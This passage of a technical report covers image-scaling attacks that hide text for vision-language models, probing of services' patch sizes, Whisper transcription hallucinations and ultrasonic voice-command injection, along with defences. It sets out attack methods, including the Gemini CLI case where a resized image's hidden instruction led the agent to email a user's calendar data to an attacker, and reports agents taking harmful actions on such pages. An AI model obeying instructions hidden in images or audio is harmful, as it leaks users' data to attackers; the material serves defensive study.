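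An attacker who chooses the image's dimensions can make a weak scaling method weaker. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, point out that OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect use nearest-neighbour scaling when the reduction factor is an odd whole number. With a factor of seven, for example, the centre of each seven-by-seven block falls exactly on one pixel, so bilinear interpolation gives that pixel all the weight.

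### The two conditions of the attack

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker starts with a source image for people to see and a target image for the model to receive. The attacker then makes a third image that looks like the source at full size but like the target when scaled down. Either effect is easy to achieve alone, since the attacker could send the source unchanged or enlarge the target.

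The attacker looks for the smallest change to the source picture that produces the target after resizing. In Quiring and colleagues' notation, S is the source, T the target and Δ the change. The attacker minimises the sum of the squared entries of Δ while keeping each pixel of the resized S + Δ within a small tolerance of the corresponding pixel in T. Common libraries shrink a picture first horizontally and then vertically, with fixed weights, so resizing amounts to multiplying the picture by two known matrices. Standard software can solve such a problem one column at a time.

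The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the output size, but nothing about the model. The attack differs from an adversarial example, which is a picture with small changes that exploit the model's own errors. Even a perfect model would describe the file wrongly, because it receives only the resized picture, which differs from the one people see when they open the file.

The dependence on size also limits the attack. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) hid small pictures in large ones for a classifier that takes 299 by 299 pixels, then gave the same files to one that takes 224 by 224. The second classifier never recognised a hidden picture, but its accuracy on the visible ones fell from 71.3% to 34.3% because scattered pixels of the hidden picture remained after downscaling. Lohn also made one file that showed a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 pixels and a boat at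 224. Colour is another limit, since it is hard to hide a black picture in a white one without leaving visible dots.

### From mislabelled sheep to stolen calendar data

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, demonstrated the attack with a picture of sheep that became a picture of a wolf when shrunk. They tested the attack against four commercial image-recognition services without knowing how any of them resized pictures. To find out, they made probe images that each contained four hidden pictures, each visible only under a particular combination of resizing method and size. There were 100 possible sizes and six combinations of library and method, so 150 probes covered every case, which took a few minutes.

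Xiao and colleagues then hid a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every picture as a sheep or a goat. Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. All four companies acknowledged the report, and the three Chinese ones were working on a fix when the paper appeared. The researchers warned that people could use the method to get banned pictures past automatic moderation. In August 2020, however, TU Braunschweig (2020) quoted the computer scientist Konrad Rieck as saying that no attacks had been reported.

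Rieck and his colleagues traced the root cause of these attacks to resizing methods that skip pixels. They tested separately whether the reduced picture matched the attacker's target and whether people could see the change in the full-size file. The reduced picture matched the target for every method tested in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and for every method tested in Pillow except bilinear, where the attack worked 87% of the time. For the second test, they asked 36 people what they saw in the full-size files. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attack images went unnoticed once the picture shrank by more than a factor of five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, the participants always noticed the hidden picture, because these methods use a wide window of pixels and an attacker has to change many of them to control the result.

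In these early attacks, the worst result was usually a wrong label. The same flaw is more dangerous in a language model that reads pictures, because the target image can be a page of text and the model may follow it as an instruction. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes attacks of this kind on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for using its models. The attacks also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's developer tool Vertex AI Studio, and Genspark, another company's product. Newer models often accept pictures of various sizes, but the systems around them may still shrink large ones first.

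The researchers first had to identify each product's resizing method. They used test pictures with checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, in which different methods leave different faults. They then hid the text in dark areas of an ordinary picture. Bicubic resizing gives some pixels in its window more weight than others, so small changes to the heavily weighted pixels can turn a dark background red in the reduced copy while the letters stay black. At full size, the contrast is too low to notice.

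In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the user had connected Zapier, a service that lets software act in other applications such as a calendar or an email account. Zapier's default configuration marked its tools as trusted, so Gemini CLI ran them without asking. The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture that contained an instruction once it was resized. The model followed the instruction and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

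Two decisions by developers allowed the misreading to lead to a theft. Automatic approval let the text in the picture trigger an action that nobody checked. If Gemini CLI had asked before sending the email, the user would probably have wondered why describing a picture required one. The tool also showed no preview of the reduced picture, so the user could not notice the text. Vertex AI Studio was arguably worse in this respect, because it displayed the full-size file, which misled the user about what the model had received.

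### How well it works on newer models

Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack without measuring how often it succeeds. Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to measure its success rate in *Chameleon*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from the same year. Their program alters a large picture, sends it to the model, scores the reply and adjusts the alteration, for up to 50 rounds. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for static attacks, which do not adapt to the model's replies. The results section reports 87% for one search method and 91% for another, with 100 trials each. It gives no separate results for the static attacks.

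The 84.5% is weak evidence for how often a hidden instruction would work, for stronger reasons than this discrepancy. The trials used only 20 pictures and one model. Zeeshan and Satti call the alterations imperceptible, but they relied on a numerical distance and did not show the pictures to anyone. Converted to decibels, a common measure of how closely two pictures match, their average distances come to about 21 and 23, and the most heavily altered *Chameleon* pictures come to about 13 and 14. In the 2020 study, Quiring and colleagues took more than 25 decibels as a strong match and counted an attack as a failure below 15. No trial gave the model the altered pictures at full size, so some of the effect may have had nothing to do with resizing.

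Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They trained an image generator to build textured scenes, such as dense foliage or woven fabric, around the shapes of hidden letters. They then asked a model to describe each picture and any text in it, first at its full size of 512 by 512 pixels and then at a reduced size. An attack succeeded if the model reported the hidden text from the reduced version but not from the full-size one.

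Zhao and colleagues fixed a set of 300 pictures before testing them on GPT-4o, from 2024, and three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus. The attack's average success rate was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, but it fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. They chose the smallest size, which is about that of an icon, as a stress test and did not assume that any service shrinks pictures so far. The attack seldom works at the sizes that current models normally use.

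They define success by what a model reports, and explicitly do not claim that people cannot see the text. People may well see it, because squinting at a picture or looking at it from across a room removes fine texture much as shrinking does, and leaves the large shapes. The success rate also depends on how strictly one counts. In a separate test on 70 pictures, one judging model counted 61.4% of the attacks as successful, and a stricter one that required an exact match counted 15.7%.

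Recovering the text did not usually lead to harm. Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages and asked two agents to navigate them. Gemini 3 Flash reported a hidden instruction on 67.67% of the pages, up from 37.33% in the baseline test, but took a harmful action on only 4.00%, up from 2.33%. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. The increases in harmful actions amount to a handful of pages, so the test provides little evidence of how often an agent would obey. But the Gemini CLI case shows that a single successful attack can do serious harm when nobody has to approve the action.

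### Finding the patches from outside

Hu and colleagues found that cutting a picture into patches can hide edges that are obvious to a person. They gave models a six-by-six grid of coloured squares and asked how many squares were along each side. When the width of a square was a whole multiple of the width of a patch, every patch fell inside a single square, so no patch contained an edge, and accuracy dropped sharply. At other widths, many patches straddled two squares and the models counted better.

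The effect resembles the trouble language models have counting letters. It also lets an outsider find the size of the patches by varying the width of the squares and noting where accuracy falls. For Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 it fell at multiples of 14 pixels, and for GPT-4.1-mini at multiples of 16. The test gave 14 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and 16 for its Qwen3-VL, which match their published settings.

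GPT-4o showed no such pattern at first, which suggested that its front end resized every picture to the same dimensions. Hu and colleagues therefore placed the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas, so that the front end resized the squares by the same factor as the canvas, whatever their width. Accuracy fell at multiples of 14 pixels on a 448-pixel canvas and at multiples of 16 pixels on a 512-pixel canvas. Both results mean that 32 patches fit across the picture. To find the size the front end used, the researchers resized pictures themselves to each of four likely sizes and compared GPT-4o's answers with those for the originals. The answers agreed most often at 512 pixels, which makes each patch 16 pixels wide.

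Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can check the results for the closed models directly, but the results fit what the companies publish. Anthropic counts tokens in patches 28 pixels wide, and OpenAI's example uses patches 32 pixels wide. These are exactly double the inferred sizes of 14 and 16 pixels, possibly because the models combine each two-by-two group of patches into one token, as the Qwen models do.

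A rougher version of the test, with about 200 pictures at each of 40 widths, costs between $10 and $50. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) described the resizing step and the model as separate targets within one system. Knowing how a service resizes pictures helps somewhat in attacking the model. Hu and colleagues used adversarial examples that took each service's resizing into account, which raised the rate at which GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen label from 78.5% to 86.5%. Examples made for Claude 3.7 raised its rate from 13.5% to 18.5%.

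The attack can also target one model. The pictures made for GPT-4o fooled Claude 3.7 only 4.5% of the time, so a filter built on one company's model might let through a picture designed to mislead another's. Hu and colleagues suggest varying the preprocessing at random, dividing pictures into patches in a way that preserves edges, and limiting queries that look like probes, but they did not measure how well these defences work. Keeping the sizes secret seems a poor defence, since an outsider can recover them with little effort and developers need them to prepare their pictures.

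### Resizing that reads every pixel

Anti-aliasing is the direct remedy for aliasing because it makes every pixel of the original contribute to the smaller picture. It blurs fine detail before or during the reduction, and area averaging is a simple form of it. Lohn tested it on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with one of each pair hidden in the other. With TensorFlow's default resizing, the classifier recognised the hidden picture 86.6% of the time and the visible one 0.2% of the time. With anti-aliasing on, it recognised the hidden picture 0.3% of the time and the visible one 82.1%. On clean pictures, anti-aliasing lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 85.0%. It can also make resizing a large picture orders of magnitude slower, though this matters little when a large model then takes seconds to answer.

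Lohn did not try attacks designed to get round the anti-aliasing. Quiring and colleagues considered such attacks in 2020 and found that area averaging blocks the false label but leaves faint traces of the hidden picture, which sometimes cause a different mistake. They therefore designed a filter that runs before resizing. It replaces each pixel that the resizing method will read with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any others that the method will read. An attacker has to change about half of the neighbourhood to control the median. In their tests, even attackers who knew about the filter could not do this without leaving strong visible marks.

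Anti-aliasing protects only against detail hidden between the pixels. In Zhao and colleagues' pictures, the letters are coarse shapes, which averaging preserves. Area averaging reduced their attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%, and a median filter did no better. Trail of Bits also advises against relying on the choice of resizing method, because so many methods and implementations exist. That choice shouldn't be the only defence, but developers should still turn anti-aliasing on, because it removes the version of the attack that is hardest for a person to notice. In 2020 it was off by default in TensorFlow and OpenCV, so developers had to know about the problem to avoid it.

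A service may also want to detect attacks, which better resizing does not do. Xiao and colleagues proposed enlarging the reduced picture again and comparing its distribution of brightness with the original's. In one example, the similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary picture and 0.50 for an attack. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, defeated this check in two ways. They hid only a small black square, which barely affected the distribution, and they adjusted larger hidden pictures to match the brightness of the visible ones. They wanted to conceal tampering with a model's training pictures, where a hidden square teaches the model to give a certain label whenever the square appears.

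Later detectors look for peaks at predictable places in the picture's frequency spectrum, which appear because an attacker has to change pixels at fixed intervals. In the 2023 study, Quiring and colleagues used these peaks to detect every attack that replaced the whole picture and 90% of those that changed only a small area. Attackers who knew about the method could avoid it. A second method, which compares the suspect pixels with their untouched neighbours, caught at least three quarters of the small changes and held up better against such attackers, so the researchers recommend using both.

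ScaleGuard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, compares the text a model reads in a picture at full size with the text it reads in nine reduced versions. It rejects the picture if the reduced versions consistently contain the same text that was absent at full size. This cut the success rate of their attack from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the attacker had adapted to it once. It rejected none of the 110 clean pictures in the two tests. It also works on coarse letters that survive averaging, which better resizing does not stop. However, the model must read every picture ten times, and the researchers did not report how long that takes.

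### Refusing, showing and confirming

If the front end never shrinks a picture, there is nothing to exploit at this step. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads and not downscaling at all. Xiao and colleagues considered rejecting every picture that isn't already the right size, and judged this suitable for a camera that always produces the same format but not for websites where people upload pictures of all sizes. A customer would be baffled if a chatbot rejected a photograph of her bill for having too many pixels.

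The application on her phone could shrink the photograph before sending it and show her the result. A limit on upload size is less strict but also helps, because the attack gets harder to hide as the reduction gets smaller. Anthropic's old limit of 8000 by 8000 pixels is too generous. On the company's standard tier, a picture that size would shrink to roughly 1,100 pixels a side, a factor of about seven, and most of Quiring and colleagues' participants missed the hidden picture above a factor of five. These figures don't show whether Anthropic's resizing method is vulnerable, but if it is, the size limit would not protect it.

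Trail of Bits wants every product that transforms a picture, including command-line tools, to show the user what the model will receive. A preview would expose text hidden by any method, and would also help users spot sideways photographs and missing labels. But the preview has to be accurate. Xiao and colleagues found that web browsers can also change what a picture appears to show when they scale it for display, so a browser that resizes the preview may show the user something different from what the model receives. A preview also doesn't help when an agent collects pictures from web pages while its user is doing something else. None of these studies tested how often people notice hidden text in a preview.

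Trail of Bits considers limits on an agent's actions the strongest defence. Text in a picture should not be able to start a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it. This is consistent with David C's rule on privileges, and it works equally well against text hidden by transparency, resizing or invisible characters. No one has measured how often users would refuse to approve a harmful action, and people who must approve dozens of harmless ones may stop reading the requests. Developers should therefore ask for confirmation only when an action sends data out, spends money or deletes something, and the request should name the recipient and show the content.

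## How does a speech system decide that someone is speaking to it?

A voice assistant's microphone picks up every sound in the room, whereas a picture reaches a model only after a person attaches it or an agent opens it. The assistant's software therefore has to separate speech from noise, and requests to the assistant from conversation between people. It does this by measuring the sound and comparing the results with a series of thresholds. These measurements do not directly show whom a person is addressing, so the assistant can respond to a line from a television programme or miss a request from its owner.

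### From sound to frames

Speech systems usually sample sound 16,000 times a second. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, these samples can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz (vibrations per second), which covers nearly everything that distinguishes one speech sound from another. Traditional telephone lines carry 8,000 samples a second and lose everything above 4,000 hertz, which is why "s" and "f" are easy to confuse on the phone.

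Whisper, a downloadable speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, groups audio samples into 25-millisecond frames and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds. It measures each frame's energy in bands spaced along the mel scale, which reflects the fact that human hearing separates low pitches more finely than high ones. One common formula converts f hertz to 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700) mels. The step from 100 to 200 hertz is about 133 mels, while the step from 7,000 to 7,100 hertz is only about 15, so the bands are narrower and more closely spaced at low frequencies than at high ones.

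The result is a mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and pitch along the other. Each number is the logarithm of the energy in one pitch band at one moment. Whisper's large-v3 model uses 128 bands, and ten seconds of sound become about 1,000 columns of 128 numbers.

### A threshold at every stage

Voice activity detection finds the stretches of audio that contain speech. The simplest detectors measure loudness, so they count a slammed door as speech and miss a whisper. Newer ones are small neural networks that estimate the probability of speech in each short stretch. With a threshold of 0.5, the software forwards a stretch that scores 0.6 and drops one that scores 0.4.

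A wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", makes an assistant start listening for a command. A small program on the device compares the latest second or two of sound with the phrase and wakes the main system if the match scores high enough. This program has to be extremely accurate because it runs all day. At ten comparisons a second, it makes 864,000 a day, so an error rate of one in 100,000 would wake the device by mistake about nine times a day.

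Once the device is awake, software has to determine when the request is over, usually by waiting for a pause of a certain length. Suppose a customer tells a banking assistant to "transfer two hundred", stops to check the bill, and adds "no, twenty". If the pause limit is short, the turn ends before the customer corrects the amount. A long limit delays every reply and gives bystanders time to add words. Some systems also use the words spoken so far, or the speaker's intonation, to estimate whether the sentence is complete.

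The recogniser then transcribes the recording. It needs a threshold too, because sometimes the right transcript is empty.

| Stage | What the threshold applies to | Accepted by mistake | Missed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice activity detection | Probability of speech | Noise, music | Quiet or unusual speech |
| Wake word | Similarity to the phrase | A similar phrase in conversation | The owner's call |
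| End of turn | Length of the pause | A bystander's words | The rest of the request |
| Transcription | Probability that there is speech to write down | Invented text | Real words |

Moving a threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and only a better measurement reduces both. Misses also accumulate along the chain. If each of the four stages handles 98% of genuine requests correctly, and their errors are independent, only about 92% of those requests make it through all four.

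### How often assistants wake by mistake

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) measured accidental activations by playing 134 hours of television programmes to smart speakers that are now several generations old. It repeated the test up to 12 times and left out any moment when a character said the wake word. Microsoft's Cortana speaker and an Amazon Echo Dot set to respond to "Echo" had the highest average rate, at 0.40 activations an hour. The highest rate for any one device and programme was 0.95 an hour, from a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*.

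Most of the phrases that caused false activations resembled the wake word. "I'm sorry" woke Apple's HomePod, which responds to "Hey Siri", and "pickle" woke the speaker set to respond to "Echo". Unclear or foreign speech also caused false activations. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused more activations per word than any other programme. Almost every activation sent audio to the manufacturer's servers. On the HomePod, a tenth of the activations lasted at least ten seconds.

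Most activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions, even though the recording was the same each time. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the microphone adds random variation or that the devices learn from earlier mistakes. Either could move a sound that scores close to the threshold across it, so a single test is poor evidence that a wake word is safe.

*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) counted 99 accidental activations for "Alexa", 77 for "Computer", 57 for "Amazon" and 43 for "Echo". Of Amazon's four wake words, "Echo" had the fewest activations in this study but the highest rate in the other. The two studies played different material, and a customer could not safely choose a wake word from either ranking. The second study also found that sounds other than speech were less likely to wake a device.

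### One phrase and a building full of glasses

Meta's smart glasses failed during a live demonstration at the company's Connect conference in September 2025, even though the wake-word detectors apparently worked correctly. Jack Mancuso, a chef demonstrating the glasses from a kitchen on Meta's campus, said "Hey Meta, start Live AI". This mode gives the assistant a continuous view of what the wearer sees and lets the wearer talk to it without repeating the wake word. When Mancuso asked how to begin a sauce, the assistant kept replying that he had already combined the ingredients. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the Wi-Fi (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo*).

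Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation, according to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025). He said the venue's loudspeakers had broadcast Mancuso's words, which started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had sent all Live AI traffic from the campus to a development server to protect the demonstration, and the audience's glasses overloaded that server. This is the company's own account, and Bosworth did not explain why an overloaded server would give that particular answer. UploadVR suggests that the server may have repeated replies stored during a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration.

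A stricter threshold would not have helped, because someone had said the phrase clearly. The glasses could not distinguish the speaker from their wearer. UploadVR points out that Alexa, Google and Siri can restrict sensitive commands to a voice they recognise, a feature that Meta's assistant lacked. That feature would probably have kept the audience's glasses from responding to Mancuso. But voice recognition adds another threshold with the same two errors, since it may reject an owner with a cold or accept her sister. It also cannot determine whether the owner is giving a command or describing the product to a friend, and it is harder to get right when someone deliberately plays sounds to deceive it.

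### Why Whisper writes text over silence

Whisper is the best-studied example of a recogniser that returns text when nobody has spoken. It is no longer the most accurate recogniser, but it is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that its large-v3 model is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month.

Whisper has an encoder, which converts the mel spectrogram into a representation of the sound, and a decoder, a language model that writes the transcript one token at a time. The decoder predicts each token from the encoder's output and the tokens already written. Clear speech largely determines the next token, but a recording of only a refrigerator's hum hardly favours any word over another, so the decoder relies on its prior, its learned expectation of which text is likely. To return an empty transcript, it would have to end the text before writing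 a word.

Whisper's training gave it little practice at deciding whether someone is speaking to it. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio without checking the transcripts by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that silence, noise and music in such data may come with arbitrary text, which teaches the model to associate non-speech audio with that text.

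The invented phrases support this explanation. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech and got words or numbers from 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Others credited a group of volunteer subtitlers. One would expect such phrases in the subtitles at the end of a video.

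The length of a recording mattered more than its content. Barański and colleagues cut or extended the same 200 sounds to different lengths and got invented text from 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. The text often changed with the length too, so a given noise does not reliably produce the same phrase.

### Inventions in real conversations

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues looked for the same fault in recordings of speech. In the spring of 2023, they sent 13,140 short interview segments to OpenAI's Whisper service. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses. Whisper added invented phrases or sentences to the transcripts of about 1.4% of the segments, and 38% of these additions included something harmful, such as violence, a false medical condition or a made-up web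 address. When one man described his wife making him a doctor's appointment, Whisper added an exchange about a handicap.

The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses are a plausible cause, since they filled 41% of the recordings with aphasia and 15% of the rest, but they don't seem to explain the whole difference. In the study's statistical model, increasing silence from 15% to 41% of a recording raises the odds of an invention by only about 28%. Longer passages of speech also raised the odds.

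By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the service, Whisper invented text on only 12 of the 187 segments where it had done so before. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same 187. This comparison favours Whisper's competitors because the researchers selected the segments on which Whisper had failed, and might have missed the other systems' failures on different segments.

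Text invented by a speech recogniser can do more damage when the transcript goes straight to a language model. The model receives "to learn more, please visit" and a web address as ordinary text tokens, and nothing in them shows that the user never said the words. Koenecke and colleagues mention prompt injection as a risk, but an attacker would find it hard to control what Whisper invents. For most users, the more likely problem is an assistant that answers a request nobody made.

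### Why the published rates differ

Published rates range from about 1% to 100%, mainly because researchers tested different recordings and counted different things:

| Study | Recordings | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews | An invented phrase | 1.4% |
| Barański and colleagues | Varied sounds without speech | Any letter or number | 40.3% |
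| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |

Every row except the first is for large-v3. The interviews have the lowest rate because every segment contained speech for the decoder to work from. That rate also leaves out any invented text that came out the same in two runs of the service, because Koenecke and colleagues found inventions by comparing the runs. Zolkepli's silence test is so small that one clip changes the result by 2.4 percentage points.

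Reported hallucination rates can also differ for the same model on the same recordings. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 street sounds, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, report a rate of 76.1% for Whisper large-v3, while Aparin and colleagues report 96.0%. In the first study, the software discarded a transcript if Whisper's estimated probability of no speech exceeded 0.6. In the second, it also required Whisper to have low confidence in the text. The extra condition makes rejection rarer, which probably explains much of the gap.

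How the recordings were cut also matters. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 wrote words over silence or repeated itself. He kept 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet, which come from YouTube videos, but only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube videos already cut down to the speech. A developer who tests only on recordings cut this way could easily conclude that the fault is rare.

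### Filters around the model

Whisper's original software filters transcripts using the same two scores that Aparin and colleagues applied. It drops text only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the tokens is below −1 (a typical token probability of about 37%). If the decoder writes "thanks for watching" with a typical token probability of 60%, the software keeps the phrase even when the no-speech probability is 0.9. Aparin and colleagues report that invented text often has high confidence and a low no-speech probability, so it passes both checks. The scores are weak evidence that text is invented because they come from the same decoder that produced it.

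These thresholds are set in the surrounding software, not in the model's weights. According to Zolkepli, the serving program vLLM has no setting for either threshold or for Whisper's check on repetitive text. An operator who moves the same weights from OpenAI's software to vLLM therefore loses the filter. Transcripts of clear speech would look the same, so the operator might not notice until the system received audio without speech, such as from a microphone left on in an empty room.

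Putting a separate voice activity detector in front of the recogniser works better than using the recogniser alone. Barański and colleagues added noise before or after short recordings that Whisper normally transcribes correctly. They measured word error rate, which divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number actually spoken, so invented words can push it above 100%. The rate was 104.8% without a detector. WebRTC, an older detector, reduced it to 68.3%, and Silero, a neural one, reduced it to 8.0%.

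They also tried deleting repetitions and known inventions from the finished transcript, which lowered the word error rate to 17.1%, or 6.5% when combined with Silero. No detectable inventions remained, but the researchers had used the same list of phrases to detect them, so the word error rate is the fairer measure. A list also has to leave out "thank you", the most common invention, because people say it so often. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a similar list from one set of sounds, and it lowered the rate on street sounds only from 76.1% to 75.4%.

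Another kind of filter uses timing. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper that times each word accurately. It invented nothing harmful when transcribing Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, but it repeated itself on 10 of them. The developers removed the repetitions by deleting tokens that lasted less than 50 milliseconds, which is too little time to say a word.

### Training for silence and speech

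Developers can also train a recogniser to return nothing when it receives noise. Zolkepli compared three OpenAI models with two that another group had trained further on Malay speech and on sounds without speech. He measured how often each model wrote words over non-speech sounds, and how often it correctly transcribed common inventions when a synthetic voice really spoke them:

| Model | Words over non-speech sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
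|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malaysian Whisper v2 | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malaysian Whisper turbo-v3 | 9.3% | 41.1% |

He concludes that quieter models delete more real speech. The quietest one returned nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a voice repeated a word or phrase. But five models are too few to establish a trend, and the quietest did not recover the fewest phrases, contrary to the paper's abstract. The phrases were also in 83 languages, and the Malay training had badly damaged both models' performance in most other languages, so they may have missed many phrases because they could no longer transcribe the language, regardless of what they had learned about silence.

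Zolkepli's own training experiment is stronger evidence. He collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent and had synthetic voices read out several thousand of the more frequent ones. He then trained large-v3 in 33 ways, each with and without these spoken phrases. Both versions also learned from ordinary speech and from silence, music and noise with empty transcripts. Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words on recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. Of the models trained without them, the one that invented words least often did so on just 7.1% of the recordings without speech, but it recovered only 29.2% of the spoken phrases.

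The model that Zolkepli considers best wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9% before retraining, and recovered 82.7% of phrases, up from 69.8%. On real recordings without speech, it wrote words on 47.8%, down from 99.9%. The starting figure is so high because he had chosen most of these recordings for large-v3's failures. The retrained model's word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, just above the 4.0% that he treats as the limit for a usable model. Among the models within that limit, the lowest rate of writing words on the recordings without speech was 61.1%.

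All the retrained models also became less accurate across a test of 58 languages. The experiment doesn't show whether the invented phrases themselves matter, because the added clips also gave the models more speech in many languages. Training another set of models on the same amount of unrelated speech would be a useful control. This is a preprint by a single author, so the idea should be tested again before anyone relies on the exact figures. The approach is still sensible, since training only on silence doesn't teach a model to keep "thank you" when somebody says it.

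### Changing the model's internal state

Two other methods from 2026 change the model's internal states while it runs and leave its weights alone. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's states on sounds that produced invented text with its states on sounds it correctly rejected. They identified a few directions that best separate the two groups, and their method removes the part of each new state that lies along them. For a single direction b of length one, the state h becomes h − (h·b)b. For example, if h is (3, 4) and b is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

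The change raises the no-speech probability, so Whisper's filter rejects more of the invented text. Applying it to every input cut the rate of invented text on street sounds from 76.1% to 0.9%, but the filter also rejected more than 10% of audiobook clips. The recommended version therefore makes the change only if the original no-speech probability is at least 0.05. It left invented text on 2.7% of street sounds and rejected 2.9% of the clearer audiobook clips and 1.4% of the harder ones.

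A separate voice activity detector did almost as well without that drawback. It left invented text on an average of 5.2% of clips across three collections of sounds, compared with 4.1% for the recommended version, and it rejected none of the audiobook clips. Audiobook readers speak clearly, so the detector might still reject hoarse or hesitant speakers. On these figures, though, it is the better choice for most services.

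Aparin and colleagues change the encoder instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the encoder's state down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. They then adjust the ten features that best predict an invention. This reduced large-v3's invention rate from 86.9% to 27.3% across their test sounds, but raised its word error rate on clear English audiobooks from 2.1% to 3.7%. On one Chinese test, the character error rate rose from 9.3% to 59.9%, probably because the second network was not trained on Chinese speech.

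Zolkepli's figures cannot be compared directly with those of the two steering methods, because the recordings and counting rules differ. Both steering papers measure success by whether Whisper's filter rejects the audio, so an operator who serves the model with vLLM would have to rebuild that filter and find a way to change the model's internal states. Retrained weights keep their effect in any software that runs the model correctly, but the operator should still test the complete system with silence, background noise and hesitant speech, because the serving software may cut or pad the audio differently.

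## Can a microphone pick up commands that people do not hear as speech?

A microphone can pick up such commands in two ways. Ultrasound, which people cannot hear, can turn into an ordinary voice signal inside the microphone. A sound that people hear as noise can also produce nearly the same measurements in a recogniser as a spoken sentence. An attacker can use either mechanism on purpose, whereas the smart speakers that Dubois and colleagues tested woke by accident.

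### How ultrasound becomes speech

People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 hertz, and many phone microphones respond to higher ones. An ideal microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the sound pressure, and a filter would then remove the ultrasound. A real microphone's output also includes a small term proportional to the square of the sound pressure. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short derivation of the effect of this squared term.

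Let v(t) be the voice command and f an ultrasonic frequency. The attacker plays a steady tone at f together with the same tone multiplied by the command, so the microphone receives

S(t) = (1 + v(t)) cos(2πft).

The microphone's output is A·S(t) + B·S(t)², plus smaller terms, where A and B depend on the device. Because cos²(x) equals ½ + ½cos(2x), the squared part is

B·S(t)² = (B/2)(1 + 2v(t) + v(t)²)(1 + cos(4πft)).

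A low-pass filter then removes everything near f and 2f, which leaves (B/2)(1 + 2v(t) + v(t)²). The constant 1 makes no sound. The 2v(t) term is the command, back at its original audible frequencies. The v(t)² term is distortion, which stays small if the command is quiet relative to the steady tone. If v peaks at 0.2, the distortion peaks at 0.04 and the command at 0.4.

The derivation assumes that the microphone responds to ultrasound, that B is large enough to matter, that the squaring happens before the filter, and that the signal arrives undistorted. Devices differ in all these respects, so a signal that works on one phone may fail on another.

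Microphones also respond to things other than sound. Liu and colleagues describe earlier attacks that sent commands by laser or magnetic field. The laser attacks worked from up to 110 metres away but required expensive equipment and a clear line of sight. The magnetic field attacks worked from 5 centimetres away.

### Longer range from smaller equipment

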